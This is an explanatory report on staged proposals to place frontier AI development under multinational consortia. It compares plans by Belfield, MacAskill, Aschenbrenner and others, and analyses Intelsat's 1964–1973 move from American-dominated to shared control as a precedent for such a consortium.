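# Staged proposals to move frontier AI from national projects to multinational consortia

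## What staged plans propose and who has published them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build these models. Since 2023, researchers have published several plans to put this work under the joint ownership or governance of several states, usually through a consortium that develops AI on its members' behalf. Some plans describe a finished world institution. Others, the staged plans, start with one country or a group of close allies that builds first and admits more states later. The staged plans are proposals by academics, think-tank researchers and one former AI company employee, not government policy.

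Most authors are planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, and the one the philosopher William MacAskill uses in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is stricter than most because it also requires the AI to do the work more cheaply than human experts would. Several authors expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to follow soon after AGI, and much of the urgency in their plans comes from that expectation.

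### Models, weights and compute

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a thief would target them, and a consortium would have to decide who keeps them.

Developers produce the weights in two steps. In pre-training, they feed the model huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model predicts the next piece badly. A frontier pre-training run uses thousands of chips for months. In post-training, developers adapt the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers, so that it follows instructions and reasons through problems. Post-training was once a small addition, but by early 2025 it was driving much of the progress, as the think tank Centre for Future Generations noted in *Building CERN for AI* (2025).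 Inference is the use of the finished model.

The economic case for a consortium rests on the difference between training and inference costs. Inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that training costs do not. A country of five million people needs as large a training run as a country of three hundred million to get an equally good model. States that share one run split a cost that each would otherwise bear in full.

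Most of the plans try to pool or limit compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue for targeting compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, and every AI system needs them, whatever its data or design. They concede that a given ability takes less compute as developers find more efficient algorithms, so a fixed limit catches less each year and somebody has to keep lowering it.

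The usual unit for a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 on about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. But governments buy chips, not FLOP, so a conversion is useful. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard of comparison, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In a real training run chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. In one hour, then, one chip does

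10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of MacAskill's note, would make member states seek approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size takes

10^27 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 7 × 10^8,

or about 700 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need some 290 days for it. The answer moves with the assumption: at 30% utilisation the run takes about 930 million chip-hours, at 50% about 560 million. Newer chips count as more than one H100 each.

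Countries hold compute unevenly. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000 and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Abecassis and colleagues reproduce. By the same arithmetic, a single run of 10^27 FLOP would take 27 days on all the American chips, about four months on all the Chinese chips and a year on all the chips in the other six G7 countries, though nobody would devote every chip to one run. The totals have grown since then, but the plans respond to this gap.

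The cost of developing frontier AI limits how many organisations can do it. Abecassis and colleagues put the most expensive training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $480 million in hardware and electricity, and the leading computing cluster at $3 billion. Extending past growth rates of 2.4 times a year for runs and 1.9 times for clusters, they project costs of $6.6 billion and $20.6 billion in 2028. They caution readers about this method and cite other forecasts that are far higher. Belfield found very few organisations that could keep up if such trends continued: Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, the AI companies in partnership with them, and their Chinese equivalents. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated, with only one to three suppliers at many steps. Several of those suppliers are in countries allied to the United States, which is why the Netherlands, home of the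 chip-machine maker ASML but of no frontier AI company, appears on lists of possible consortium founders.

### Three ways to widen a project

A staged plan begins with a national or small allied AI project and later widens its membership, ownership or governance. The first stage has to work without the participants who join later. This definition excludes treaties that need most of the world to join before anything starts, and projects whose founders do not intend to bring in others.

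"Widening" a project can mean adding members, owners or voters, and the plans combine these differently. Members are states that sign the founding agreement and take on its duties, such as a promise not to train large models elsewhere. Owners hold shares and draw profits, while voters have a say in decisions. At CERN, the European physics laboratory whose name many AI plans borrow, members are also voters. Each member state has one vote on the council, according to an assessment of the CERN model by the London institute Chatham House.

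In the AI plans, joining a project or sharing its profits often does not bring a say in its decisions. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a company can buy shares and collect profits but cannot vote, and a country that stays outside still receives a fraction of the profits if it respects the training limits. Under Belfield's plan, allies would join and help to pay, but the United States government would remain the main decision-maker and would notify or consult the rest. A government could therefore truthfully call such a project international while keeping all its decision-making power.

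### Plans that start with the United States

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its fourth part, *The Project*, he forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, more likely through contracts and a joint venture with the leading companies than through outright nationalisation. He hoped that an alliance of democracies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, would develop superintelligence together, and that a wider group of countries would receive peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. The plan is staged in outline because the national project comes first, but Aschenbrenner attached no date or condition to the alliance.

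Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction, not a recommendation, and as a prediction its record so far is poor. Dubach reviewed the forecasts in a May 2026 blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and found that most of the technical ones were on course but the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. Some of the forecasts have deadlines as late as 2028.

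Belfield's plan, from September 2024, has the clearest sequence of steps. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would first agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance. They would then build a cluster and train one frontier model on it. If they judged the pilot a success, they would repeat it on a larger scale with the following generation of chips. In the fourth phase, the remaining private and national projects would merge into the joint one. The partners would wait until the fifth phase to make agreements with adversaries, who would not become members. The joint project would be the main site of monitoring for those agreements. Belfield calls the path stylised and acknowledges that such institutions may take years or decades to build.

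MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and a group of mostly Western states founded in 1964. In 2025 he and Rose Hadshar published a study of its history. Forethought, the research organisation behind the work, presents Intelsat as proof that a multilateral project can build a commercially and strategically important technology. Under the design in the January 2026 note, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other states could join later and buy shares in stages. The founding treaty would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

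MacAskill's plan is the only one that both provides for later members, owners and voters and sets a deadline for renegotiating the whole arrangement. He holds only tentatively that such a project is feasible and desirable, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and does not plan to take the work further. In a footnote, he adds that he has grown more hesitant since the first draft because he now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI's improvement of its own software will cause only a muted acceleration and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

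### Plans that start elsewhere, or with shareholders

The Centre for Future Generations proposes starting in Europe. Its 2024 report set out the principles of a "CERN for AI" and estimated the cost at €30 to €35 billion over three years, and its 2025 blueprint described the institution. The founding members would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later entrants could join at a lower tier with access to less sensitive research, but only full members would vote. The plan includes a procedure for admitting new members but no timetable. It is closer to official politics than the other plans, because the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already called for a CERN for AI.

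Chatham House uses the label "CERN for AI" for a body that would study AI safety and might build no frontier systems of its own. Belfield notes that people often use the label for an allied frontier project too, but thinks the comparison is misleading because CERN's physics has little military use and frontier AI has a great deal. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay for graded access to an American-led project, is a better analogy.

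Abecassis and his 28 co-authors, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, address what they call bridge powers, states with real AI talent and resources but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. They propose that a group of these states build frontier models without either leader. They do not say which countries should go first and leave most of the terms to the founders, but they want flexible participation, from founding members down to research partners. These are grades of participation more than a sequence of stages, although a state could presumably move up from one to the next.

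The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes widening ownership rather than membership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and investors from anywhere, including foreign governments, can buy their shares. The host government regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. Bostrom thinks today's stock-market arrangements already come close to this, and he is partly arguing against nationalisation. The plan is not staged in the sense used here, because it has no later stage at which states take charge, but it is a fair challenge to staged plans because buying shares requires no treaty. Bostrom says in a preamble that he lacks high conviction in the model and wrote it up so that others could compare it with the alternatives.

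### Plans that describe an end state or begin with a halt

MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The authors set political feasibility aside and describe the route in a few sentences. The United States and a small group of other countries would ban large training runs at home, and those bans would become the basis of a treaty and then of the consortium. The plan starts with these bans and has no national project for others to join. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, suggests a similar rule, under which only an international joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI.

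*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes a plan in phases, but the plan does not open a national project to other countries. In the first phase, countries pass laws and create institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase builds international oversight that can survive geopolitical rivalry and sets up a joint international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. The third develops the science for powerful AI under human control. Restraint would spread from country to country first, and the laboratory would be a new institution.

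Two more recent works share that order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China first halt dangerous advances. One of its conditions for ending the halt is a cautious, globally monitored development project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examines a joint project as one of several possible conditions for relaxing such an agreement. It argues that the project would help safety research because companies that now compete would no longer have to, but raises doubts about its political feasibility. The project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and if it succeeded, it could become powerful relative to any single signatory. In a staged plan, the danger is instead that the founder is too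 strong from the start.

| Plan | Date | Who starts | Who joins later | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | 2023 | The US and a few other states, with national bans | Any state that signs the treaty | One secure institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI |
| Aschenbrenner, *The Project* | June 2024 | The US government with the leading companies | Allied democracies; other countries receive benefits only | A US-led alliance with superintelligence and a non-proliferation regime |
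| Belfield | September 2024 | The US, allies and companies, with a pilot | Remaining private and national projects | One allied project, with agreements with adversaries |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Individual countries, with laws against superintelligence | States under international oversight | Powerful AI under human control |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2024 and 2025 | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Partial members and further full members | A public institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI |
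| Bostrom | July 2025 | One or more companies | Investors anywhere, including governments | Shareholder-owned AGI under government regulation |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | A coalition led by the US and China, with a halt | Other states | Development resumes under conditions that include a monitored global project |
| Abecassis and colleagues | November 2025 | A group of bridge powers | Research partners and other participants | Shared frontier models, independent of the US and China |
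| Forethought (MacAskill) | January 2026 | The US and eight allies | States, economic areas and very large companies | A sole developer of AGI under a permanent treaty |
| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | July 2026 | States already under a joint halt | Not specified | One global project, with limits on everyone else |

The plans differ sharply on China's role. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that China could champion the consortium, and Scher and colleagues' plan requires it to co-lead from the start. Aschenbrenner's project exists to beat China, and Belfield judges a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Bostrom would encourage rival powers to buy shares, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. MacAskill would invite China to join but not as a founder, because he presumes the US government would refuse anything more. He also leaves Taiwan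 off the list of founders to make China more likely to sign, although the project would depend on Taiwanese factories for its chips.

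## How Intelsat moved from American control to shared control

MacAskill's plan takes its two-treaty structure from Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. Intelsat owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents, while its members owned the ground stations. Under the first treaty, of 1964, the United States held a majority of the votes and an American company ran the system. The second treaty, which took effect in 1973, ended the American majority immediately and the company's management six years later. AI planners cite the case because a leading country promised to share control later and then did so.

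### COMSAT and the interim agreements

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, in August 1962 and directed it to raise private money and find foreign partners for a global system, as Katkin (2005) recounts in *Communication Breakdown?*, a legal history of Intelsat's privatisation. Telecommunications carriers took half of its shares and the general public took the rest. Each group had six representatives on the board, and the US president appointed three more directors.

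Several senators filibustered the bill because they thought the United States should keep its technology and lease circuits to other countries instead of taking them on as partners. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation to the Intelsat talks, described the dispute in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985).

The US government settled on an international system before consulting any other country, according to MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). It kept the talks away from the United Nations, where it expected demands for one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The interim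 agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after the Communications Satellite Act.

Each member took on a quota, a fixed percentage of the cost, and owned the same percentage of the satellites. The agreements put the total cost at $200 million. COMSAT had raised that much by selling shares two months earlier, so it could have paid for the system alone. It became the system's manager and answered to an Interim Communications Satellite Committee, on which each member's votes equalled its quota.

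### How the interim votes worked

The negotiators based the quotas on international telephone traffic, as an estimate of how much each country would use the satellites. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Later members could hold at most 17% of the votes in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion to make room for them. The American minimum would therefore be 83% of 60.1%, or 49.9%, which is less than half.

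The annex to the agreements settles the matter. In HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British government's printed edition, the American quota is 61.0 in both the English and the French text. With that figure the nineteen founding quotas add up to exactly 100, and with 60.1 they would add up to 99.1. Forethought seems to have swapped two digits. The true minimum is

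61.0 × 0.83 = 50.63,

slightly above the 50.5% in the study. The same calculation gives the position of the other founders:

| Members | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers held the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European states, including the Vatican | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win alone. But it could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required members with at least 8.5 votes besides the largest member's. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so a European boycott could not stop a meeting if all three attended.

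Fourteen kinds of decision required more. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the charges for use and the terms on which new states could join. For these, the members in favour needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. At the start that meant

61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5 votes.

The other members had 39 votes and could never reach the required total without the United States. The United States also needed some European votes, since the support of its three non-European partners left it four votes short. Britain, France or West Germany alone could have made up the difference, as could Italy and Switzerland together.

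If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the number of extra votes needed on some matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply exactly enough, so a united Europe could delay the United States but not stop it. The lower requirement applied only to the type of satellite, budget categories, contracts and launches for the first satellite and the first system with basic global coverage. Later improvements still needed the full 12.5.

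The thresholds stayed the same when the quotas shrank, so new members altered the balance. If newcomers with 4.4% of the votes had joined Canada, Australia and Japan in siding with the United States, together they would have supplied the 12.5 extra votes the United States needed, and the Europeans could no longer have blocked anything by themselves. The newcomers could equally have sided with Europe. In either case, the American veto was safe until the American share fell to 43.75%, when the other members could pass one of the fourteen decisions on their own.

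Newcomers gained influence slowly, though. From early 1966, the committee admitted small countries to Intelsat with a quota of 0.05% each, and it would have taken 340 of them to fill the 17% available to newcomers. A seat on the committee required a quota of 1.5%, which countries could combine their quotas to reach, and thirteen Arab countries shared one seat this way.

Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, as the agreement required it to try to do. The voting thresholds probably mattered most as a guide to what each side could get if the others refused to compromise.

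### The promise to renegotiate

The Europeans accepted these terms in return for a second negotiation. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so Europe would bargain from a stronger position later. The American negotiators therefore tried to make the interim period as long as they could.

The interim agreement set dates for the second negotiation. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The parties would aim to have the new treaty in force by 1 January 1970. The treaty had to protect the members' investments, stay open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, and let all its parties contribute to general policy. The interim agreement did not specify how votes would change.

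There was also no penalty for delay. The interim terms would stay in force until the new treaty replaced them, so any delay prolonged the American majority. The treaty was three years late. The deadline still had some effect, because the committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened on 24 February 1969.

By then the system was working. COMSAT had launched the first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. The agreement had aimed for global coverage by late 1967, but Intelsat reached it in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its membership had grown from nineteen founders to 69 states, and Washburn recalled that most of them wanted a truly international organisation instead of an American one.

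### The talks of 1969 to 1971

American officials knew before the conference that they would have to make concessions. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle, Miller and colleagues, 1968), a series of internal papers, recommended giving each government one vote at the conference and requiring a two-thirds majority for the final text. The officials doubted that consensus, which the 1964 talks had used, would work among 63 countries with entrenched disagreements. They also warned that any American request for weighted votes would anger the partners and look like a bid to dominate. The United States therefore entered the renegotiation without the voting majority it had on the committee.

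In 1967 the United States proposed that important decisions should need two-thirds of the weighted votes. It expected to hold more than a third for at least three to five years, so this rule would have preserved its veto. It also offered to cap any one country's votes at 50%. The European governments replied that no single country, and no two or three of the largest together, should be able to block or impose a decision. Another paper concluded that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable" and considered what the United States could get for giving it up, such as a guarantee that COMSAT would stay on as manager for a fixed number of years.

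American officials were not very worried about losing the US veto. They reasoned that if the rules prevented any two members from blocking a decision together, the United States could almost certainly find two or more others unwilling to overrule it on something important. They preferred such a rule to a cut in American votes, which would also have made it harder for the United States to pass its own proposals.

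Regional satellites caused as much trouble as the votes. The United States wanted a single global system, while France and West Germany were planning a satellite, Symphonie, that might be used to link French-speaking countries. *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a November memorandum from the White House Office of Telecommunications Management, records officials' fear that the heaviest users would build systems for their own needs and leave the smaller countries behind. The officials believed France wanted a loose confederation of three regional systems, with the United States dominant in the Americas, France in Europe and Africa, and the Soviet Union in Asia. Their answer was to refuse to launch any satellite that conflicted with Intelsat's aims, at a time when no other Western country could put a communications satellite into orbit.

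President Nixon expected the talks to end in 1969, but they took 27 months. The breakthrough came in 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a package of compromises. The United States had brought both countries into the 1964 talks to balance Europe, and they now mediated. A smaller package in the spring of 1971 settled most of the remaining issues. The conference agreed the treaty's text in May, and governments began signing it on 20 August. On 15 December 1972 Nixon announced in his *Statement on Receiving Necessary Ratifications* (1972) that enough governments had ratified the treaty. It came into force on 12 February 1973.

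### What changed in 1973

Three bodies replaced the committee. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), governments met every two years in an Assembly of Parties to consider general policy, amendments and relations with other states. Each government had one vote, and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The telecommunications organizations that each country had appointed, including COMSAT, met once a year in a Meeting of Signatories, which set general rules on charges and access to the satellites. Forethought describes votes in this meeting as weighted by use, but Katkin, citing the treaty, found that each member had one vote. The Board of Governors made the main business decisions, and its members' votes depended on their investment.

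The one-country-one-vote bodies thus ranked higher, but the Board controlled the budget, the contracts and the satellites. This was close to what American officials had wanted in 1968, when they hoped to give the Assembly enough work to seem real to small members without letting it take over the basic decisions. Washburn believed that the developing countries were satisfied in the end, because they could combine to win seats on the Board, which met about every six weeks.

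Each country's share of the investment and ownership now matched its share of the traffic. No country could cast more than 40% of the votes on the Board, however much it owned. The treaty dropped the old minimum on the American share, which could now fall as other countries used the satellites more. By 1999 it was about 22%, and the 40% cap had long had no effect.

COMSAT kept the technical management for six more years under a contract, while the organisation's own staff took over finance and some administration. In 1979 the staff took over the rest, although they were to contract out as much work as was practical.

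Members could now also set up separate satellite systems. They first had to submit their plans to the Board, which advised the Assembly on whether the system would interfere technically with Intelsat or do it "significant economic harm". The Assembly then gave its opinion, but a country could go ahead even if the Assembly objected. The negotiators had argued at length about penalties and decided against any.

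This was a large American concession on paper, but a European system still needed an American rocket. In his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* of January 1971, U. Alexis Johnson reassured COMSAT's president that the United States would promise a launch in advance only for systems that two-thirds of the Assembly had approved. Johnson saw almost no chance of such a majority against American opposition. But the government could not be as strict as COMSAT wished, because it was also trying to persuade the Europeans to help pay for the American space programme after Apollo. Europe did not have its own launcher until Ariane in 1979, the year COMSAT's management ended.

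### Why the United States accepted

The 1964 promise required the United States to hold a conference, but not to accept a 40% cap. The cap was tolerable partly because American use of the satellites, though growing, was growing more slowly than other countries' total use. Washburn told the COMSAT History Project that COMSAT's managers saw this coming and knew their percentage would fall anyway. The United States still gave something up in the new treaty, because under the interim rules its share could not have dropped below 50.6% regardless of traffic. But keeping the old terms would have meant holding a majority against the wishes of nearly 80 members whose traffic the system needed.

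The United States had also already made the choices it cared about most. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had planned a network of medium-altitude satellites that would mainly have served rich countries. The government wanted poorer countries to be able to join, so it favored geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with cheaper ground stations. It got them under the interim agreements. Forethought describes the bargain as trading long-term influence for speed and short-term influence, and the record supports this.

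COMSAT's six years as manager match what American officials had suggested in 1968 as a condition for giving up the veto, though the papers do not prove a direct trade. Washburn remembered that COMSAT's chairman, James McCormick, seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

### From the handover to privatisation

The shared organisation lasted less than thirty years, and the United States did much to end it. Intelsat approved a few regional systems from the late 1970s onwards. In November 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required separate American satellites on international routes. In January 1985 Intelsat's members passed a resolution urging states not to take part in such systems between the United States and Europe. All 108 members other than the United States supported it. The American regulator licensed the first separate systems anyway, and in 1988 a private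 company, PanAmSat, launched a satellite over the Atlantic. The United States had opposed separate systems fifteen years earlier, but it now benefited because there were no penalties for setting them up.

The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable also opened in 1988. By 1996, cables carried three times as many switched calls to and from the United States as satellites did, excluding traffic with Canada and Mexico. Intelsat still had to serve every part of the world and charge all users the same rate for the same service, so when competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes, it had to cut them everywhere. Its director general complained to Congress in 1998 that decisions took too long because they required negotiation among 143 members.

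Congress ordered Intelsat's privatisation in the ORBIT Act of 2000. Intelsat began privatising in July 2001, and private investors bought its satellites for $5 billion in 2005. A small treaty organisation remained to ensure that the new owners kept serving poor countries. According to Forethought, the end of the Cold War had weakened the original American motive of winning influence in the developing world. Katkin puts more weight on competitors' complaints about Intelsat's legal privileges, including its exemption from tax and immunity from lawsuits.

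### How far the analogy reaches

Forethought is right to treat Intelsat as a proof of concept if that means governments can set up such a project quickly and make it work. But Intelsat is one case, and the conditions were unusually good. The American government had paid for much of the early research and controlled the rockets, and Congress could create COMSAT before any company had a commercial satellite service to defend. Frontier AI already belongs to private companies with their own investors and customers. An AI consortium would have to buy, merge or regulate these companies before it could put a single manager in charge.

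Military use was also easier to set aside with satellites than it would be with AI. The armed forces wanted satellite communications too, but they built separate systems for their secret traffic. Even so, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military programmes. The same AI model could write business software and plan cyberattacks, so there is no obvious way to separate civilian from military use. Forethought accepts that this makes an AI version of Intelsat harder, and suggests giving a few close allies full technical access and everyone else less.

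The most serious difference from AI is that the United States still needed its partners after Intelsat succeeded. Even excellent American satellites could earn nothing on an international telephone route unless the country at the other end built a ground station or allowed one. The system also needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by one vote per country. Each new member made the network more useful to the others. An AI system can do valuable work inside one country without any foreign equipment, so a government that had AGI might value its allies' cooperation less than before.

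Forethought replies that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites. In the 1960s, the country had a commanding technical lead and needed no foreign technology. Today it relies on Taiwan's chip factories and ASML's machines. Many of the researchers are also foreign, and some might join a multilateral project more willingly than an American one. The allies could therefore ask for better terms at the outset than the Europeans got in 1964, although Forethought expects this would slow the talks.

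This is a good reason for the United States to sign a first treaty, but a weaker reason to expect it to give up control in a second one. Forethought notes that the dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry or had already acquired enough chips. Ageing chips and the demand for better ones would prolong the dependence, but perhaps not for long if AI sped up the building of factories at home. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so later concessions looked minor to Washington and valuable to Europe. An AI leader might expect its lead to grow, and Forethought accepts that it would then be less willing to make the same trade. MacAskill's deadline for the permanent treaty, up to five years after AGI, could fall when the allies have the least bargaining power.

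Intelsat's last two decades support that worry. In 1984 the United States still needed a foreign partner to complete each international call, but it no longer needed Intelsat to reach that partner. Allies who accept a minority vote in an AI project would be safer if they still controlled something the leader needed, such as the supply of new chips, when it was time to negotiate the second treaty.

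## Why a leading country would let allies in

An American-led plan has to persuade the US government to share a project that it or American companies could run alone, and persuade allies to accept a minority share rather than stay outside. MacAskill argues in a note for Forethought that if the United States builds AGI alone, other countries will have little control over it or its benefits, and at worst will lose all power over their own future. That gives allies a reason to join, but it is harder to show what the United States would gain by letting them in.

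### The nine founders

MacAskill chose the United States and its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as founders because they already have procedures for sharing secrets, which a project guarding model weights would need. He chose the other four founders, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan, because they have power over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it buys the machines' mirrors and lasers from German firms. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory in AI chips, and Japan supplies chemicals and factory equipment.

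He concedes that this list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. But he argues that a broader one may not be feasible, because any such project needs the United States, which would probably refuse to have less influence.

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to keep open the chance that China will join. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the forum edition of the note, he suggests that Taiwan could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, and might get its shares at a discount in return for providing chip factories. Leaving Taiwan out gives up a lot for a Chinese membership that may never happen. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would need, warns that AI chips are largely made and packaged in Taiwan, and that moving such supply chains to the United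 States would take years. Without Taiwan, the allies would be bargaining without the partner whose refusal would hurt the United States soonest.

MacAskill's sequence begins with advocacy inside the United States, which prompts the government to open talks. A small group of other democracies first forms a coalition, then strikes a deal with Washington, and the founders invite everyone else afterward. MacAskill keeps the first group small because small groups agree faster, as Intelsat's founders did. He wants the allies to combine beforehand so that they can bargain harder and effectively check American power. But the United States used Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the European bloc in 1964. All three are among MacAskill's eight allies, and Washington could again try to deal with them separately.

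### What the allies can offer

Money is the first item on MacAskill's list, but the sums are less attractive to Washington than they look. On current trends, he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Under his plan the United States would put up 52% of the capital and the eight allies 15% between them, or $150 billion for a run of that size. But he also wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise. If the run is three times larger, the American share comes to

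3 × 0.52 = 1.56

times the cost of the run that would have happened anyway. If it is ten times larger, the figure is 5.2. Sharing costs would therefore buy the United States a bigger project, not a cheaper one. Private investors also pay for most frontier training now, whereas the American share of a treaty organisation would probably have to come from Congress.

Allies can also offer talent. MacAskill expects foreign researchers to grow uneasy about building AGI in the United States if the result would be American dominance. Some of the best American researchers might not want to work for a purely national project either, particularly under a president they dislike. They might also accept strict security rules more readily in an international project. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and high salaries have so far drawn foreign researchers to American companies without any treaty.

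Security of supply is probably worth more. The chip states could promise the project first place in the queue, press ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to expand, and refuse to sell to countries that break the training limits. The United States could not replace these suppliers within a few years at any price. But it already gets part of this without giving anything in return. American companies buy most of the world's AI chips, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2023, partly at American urging. That leaves the allies to offer a guarantee that this will continue.

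Allied governments would also make the project more legitimate and harder for one leader to abuse. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, illustrate this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If four leaders would have to conspire to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all four want to is

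0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or about one in 600. The model treats the leaders as independent, although political movements often spread between countries. It also applies only where several governments really must agree. With 52% of the votes, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone, and for those the relevant number of leaders is one. Major decisions would need other founders' consent, so the protection depends on which decisions count as major.

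It is odd to present limits on presidential power as a benefit to the United States. They might appeal to Congress or to American voters, but the president who has to sign the treaty would be giving up some power.

### What they can threaten

MacAskill gives a long list of threats that allies could make, but says many are far outside what governments would do today. Allies could withhold chips and lithography machines or supply them to China instead. They could forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival. They could also buy up chips and promise to use them only in an international project. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war.

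The allies would be unlikely to carry out the military threats, because most of them depend on the United States for their defence. China or Russia might carry them out, but that gives Washington a reason to reassure its adversaries, not to give an ally such as Canada a vote. Selling advanced machines to China would damage the allies' own security. A democracy would also struggle to stop its researchers from working abroad, since the most valuable ones could emigrate.

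Denying market access is a more ordinary threat, and governments know how to use it. But Germany and the Netherlands could not close their markets on their own, because the European Union sets trade policy for all its members and is not one of the plan's founders.

Allies' remaining leverage is the supply of chips. If South Korea refused to export memory, production of AI chips would slow within months. A Dutch refusal to ship lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because installed machines would keep working, and most of those are in Asian factories, not American ones. The United States could also retaliate, for example by cutting off the light sources that ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, gets from its subsidiary in California. Both governments could carry out the threat, but doing so would badly hurt their own most valuable companies, so the threat is believable only if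 they think the alternative is worse.

Whether they would think so depends on what they expect from AI. MacAskill distinguishes two scenarios. In one, the American political elite expects AI to matter about as much as electricity, flight or the internet. In the other, it takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Algorithms might then become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, and the economy might begin to double annually. Cost-sharing matters more in the first scenario. In the second, governments that fear total disempowerment might do things that seem absurd now, and the United States would accept much larger costs. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second scenario, but that the first, or something close to it, is more likely to happen.

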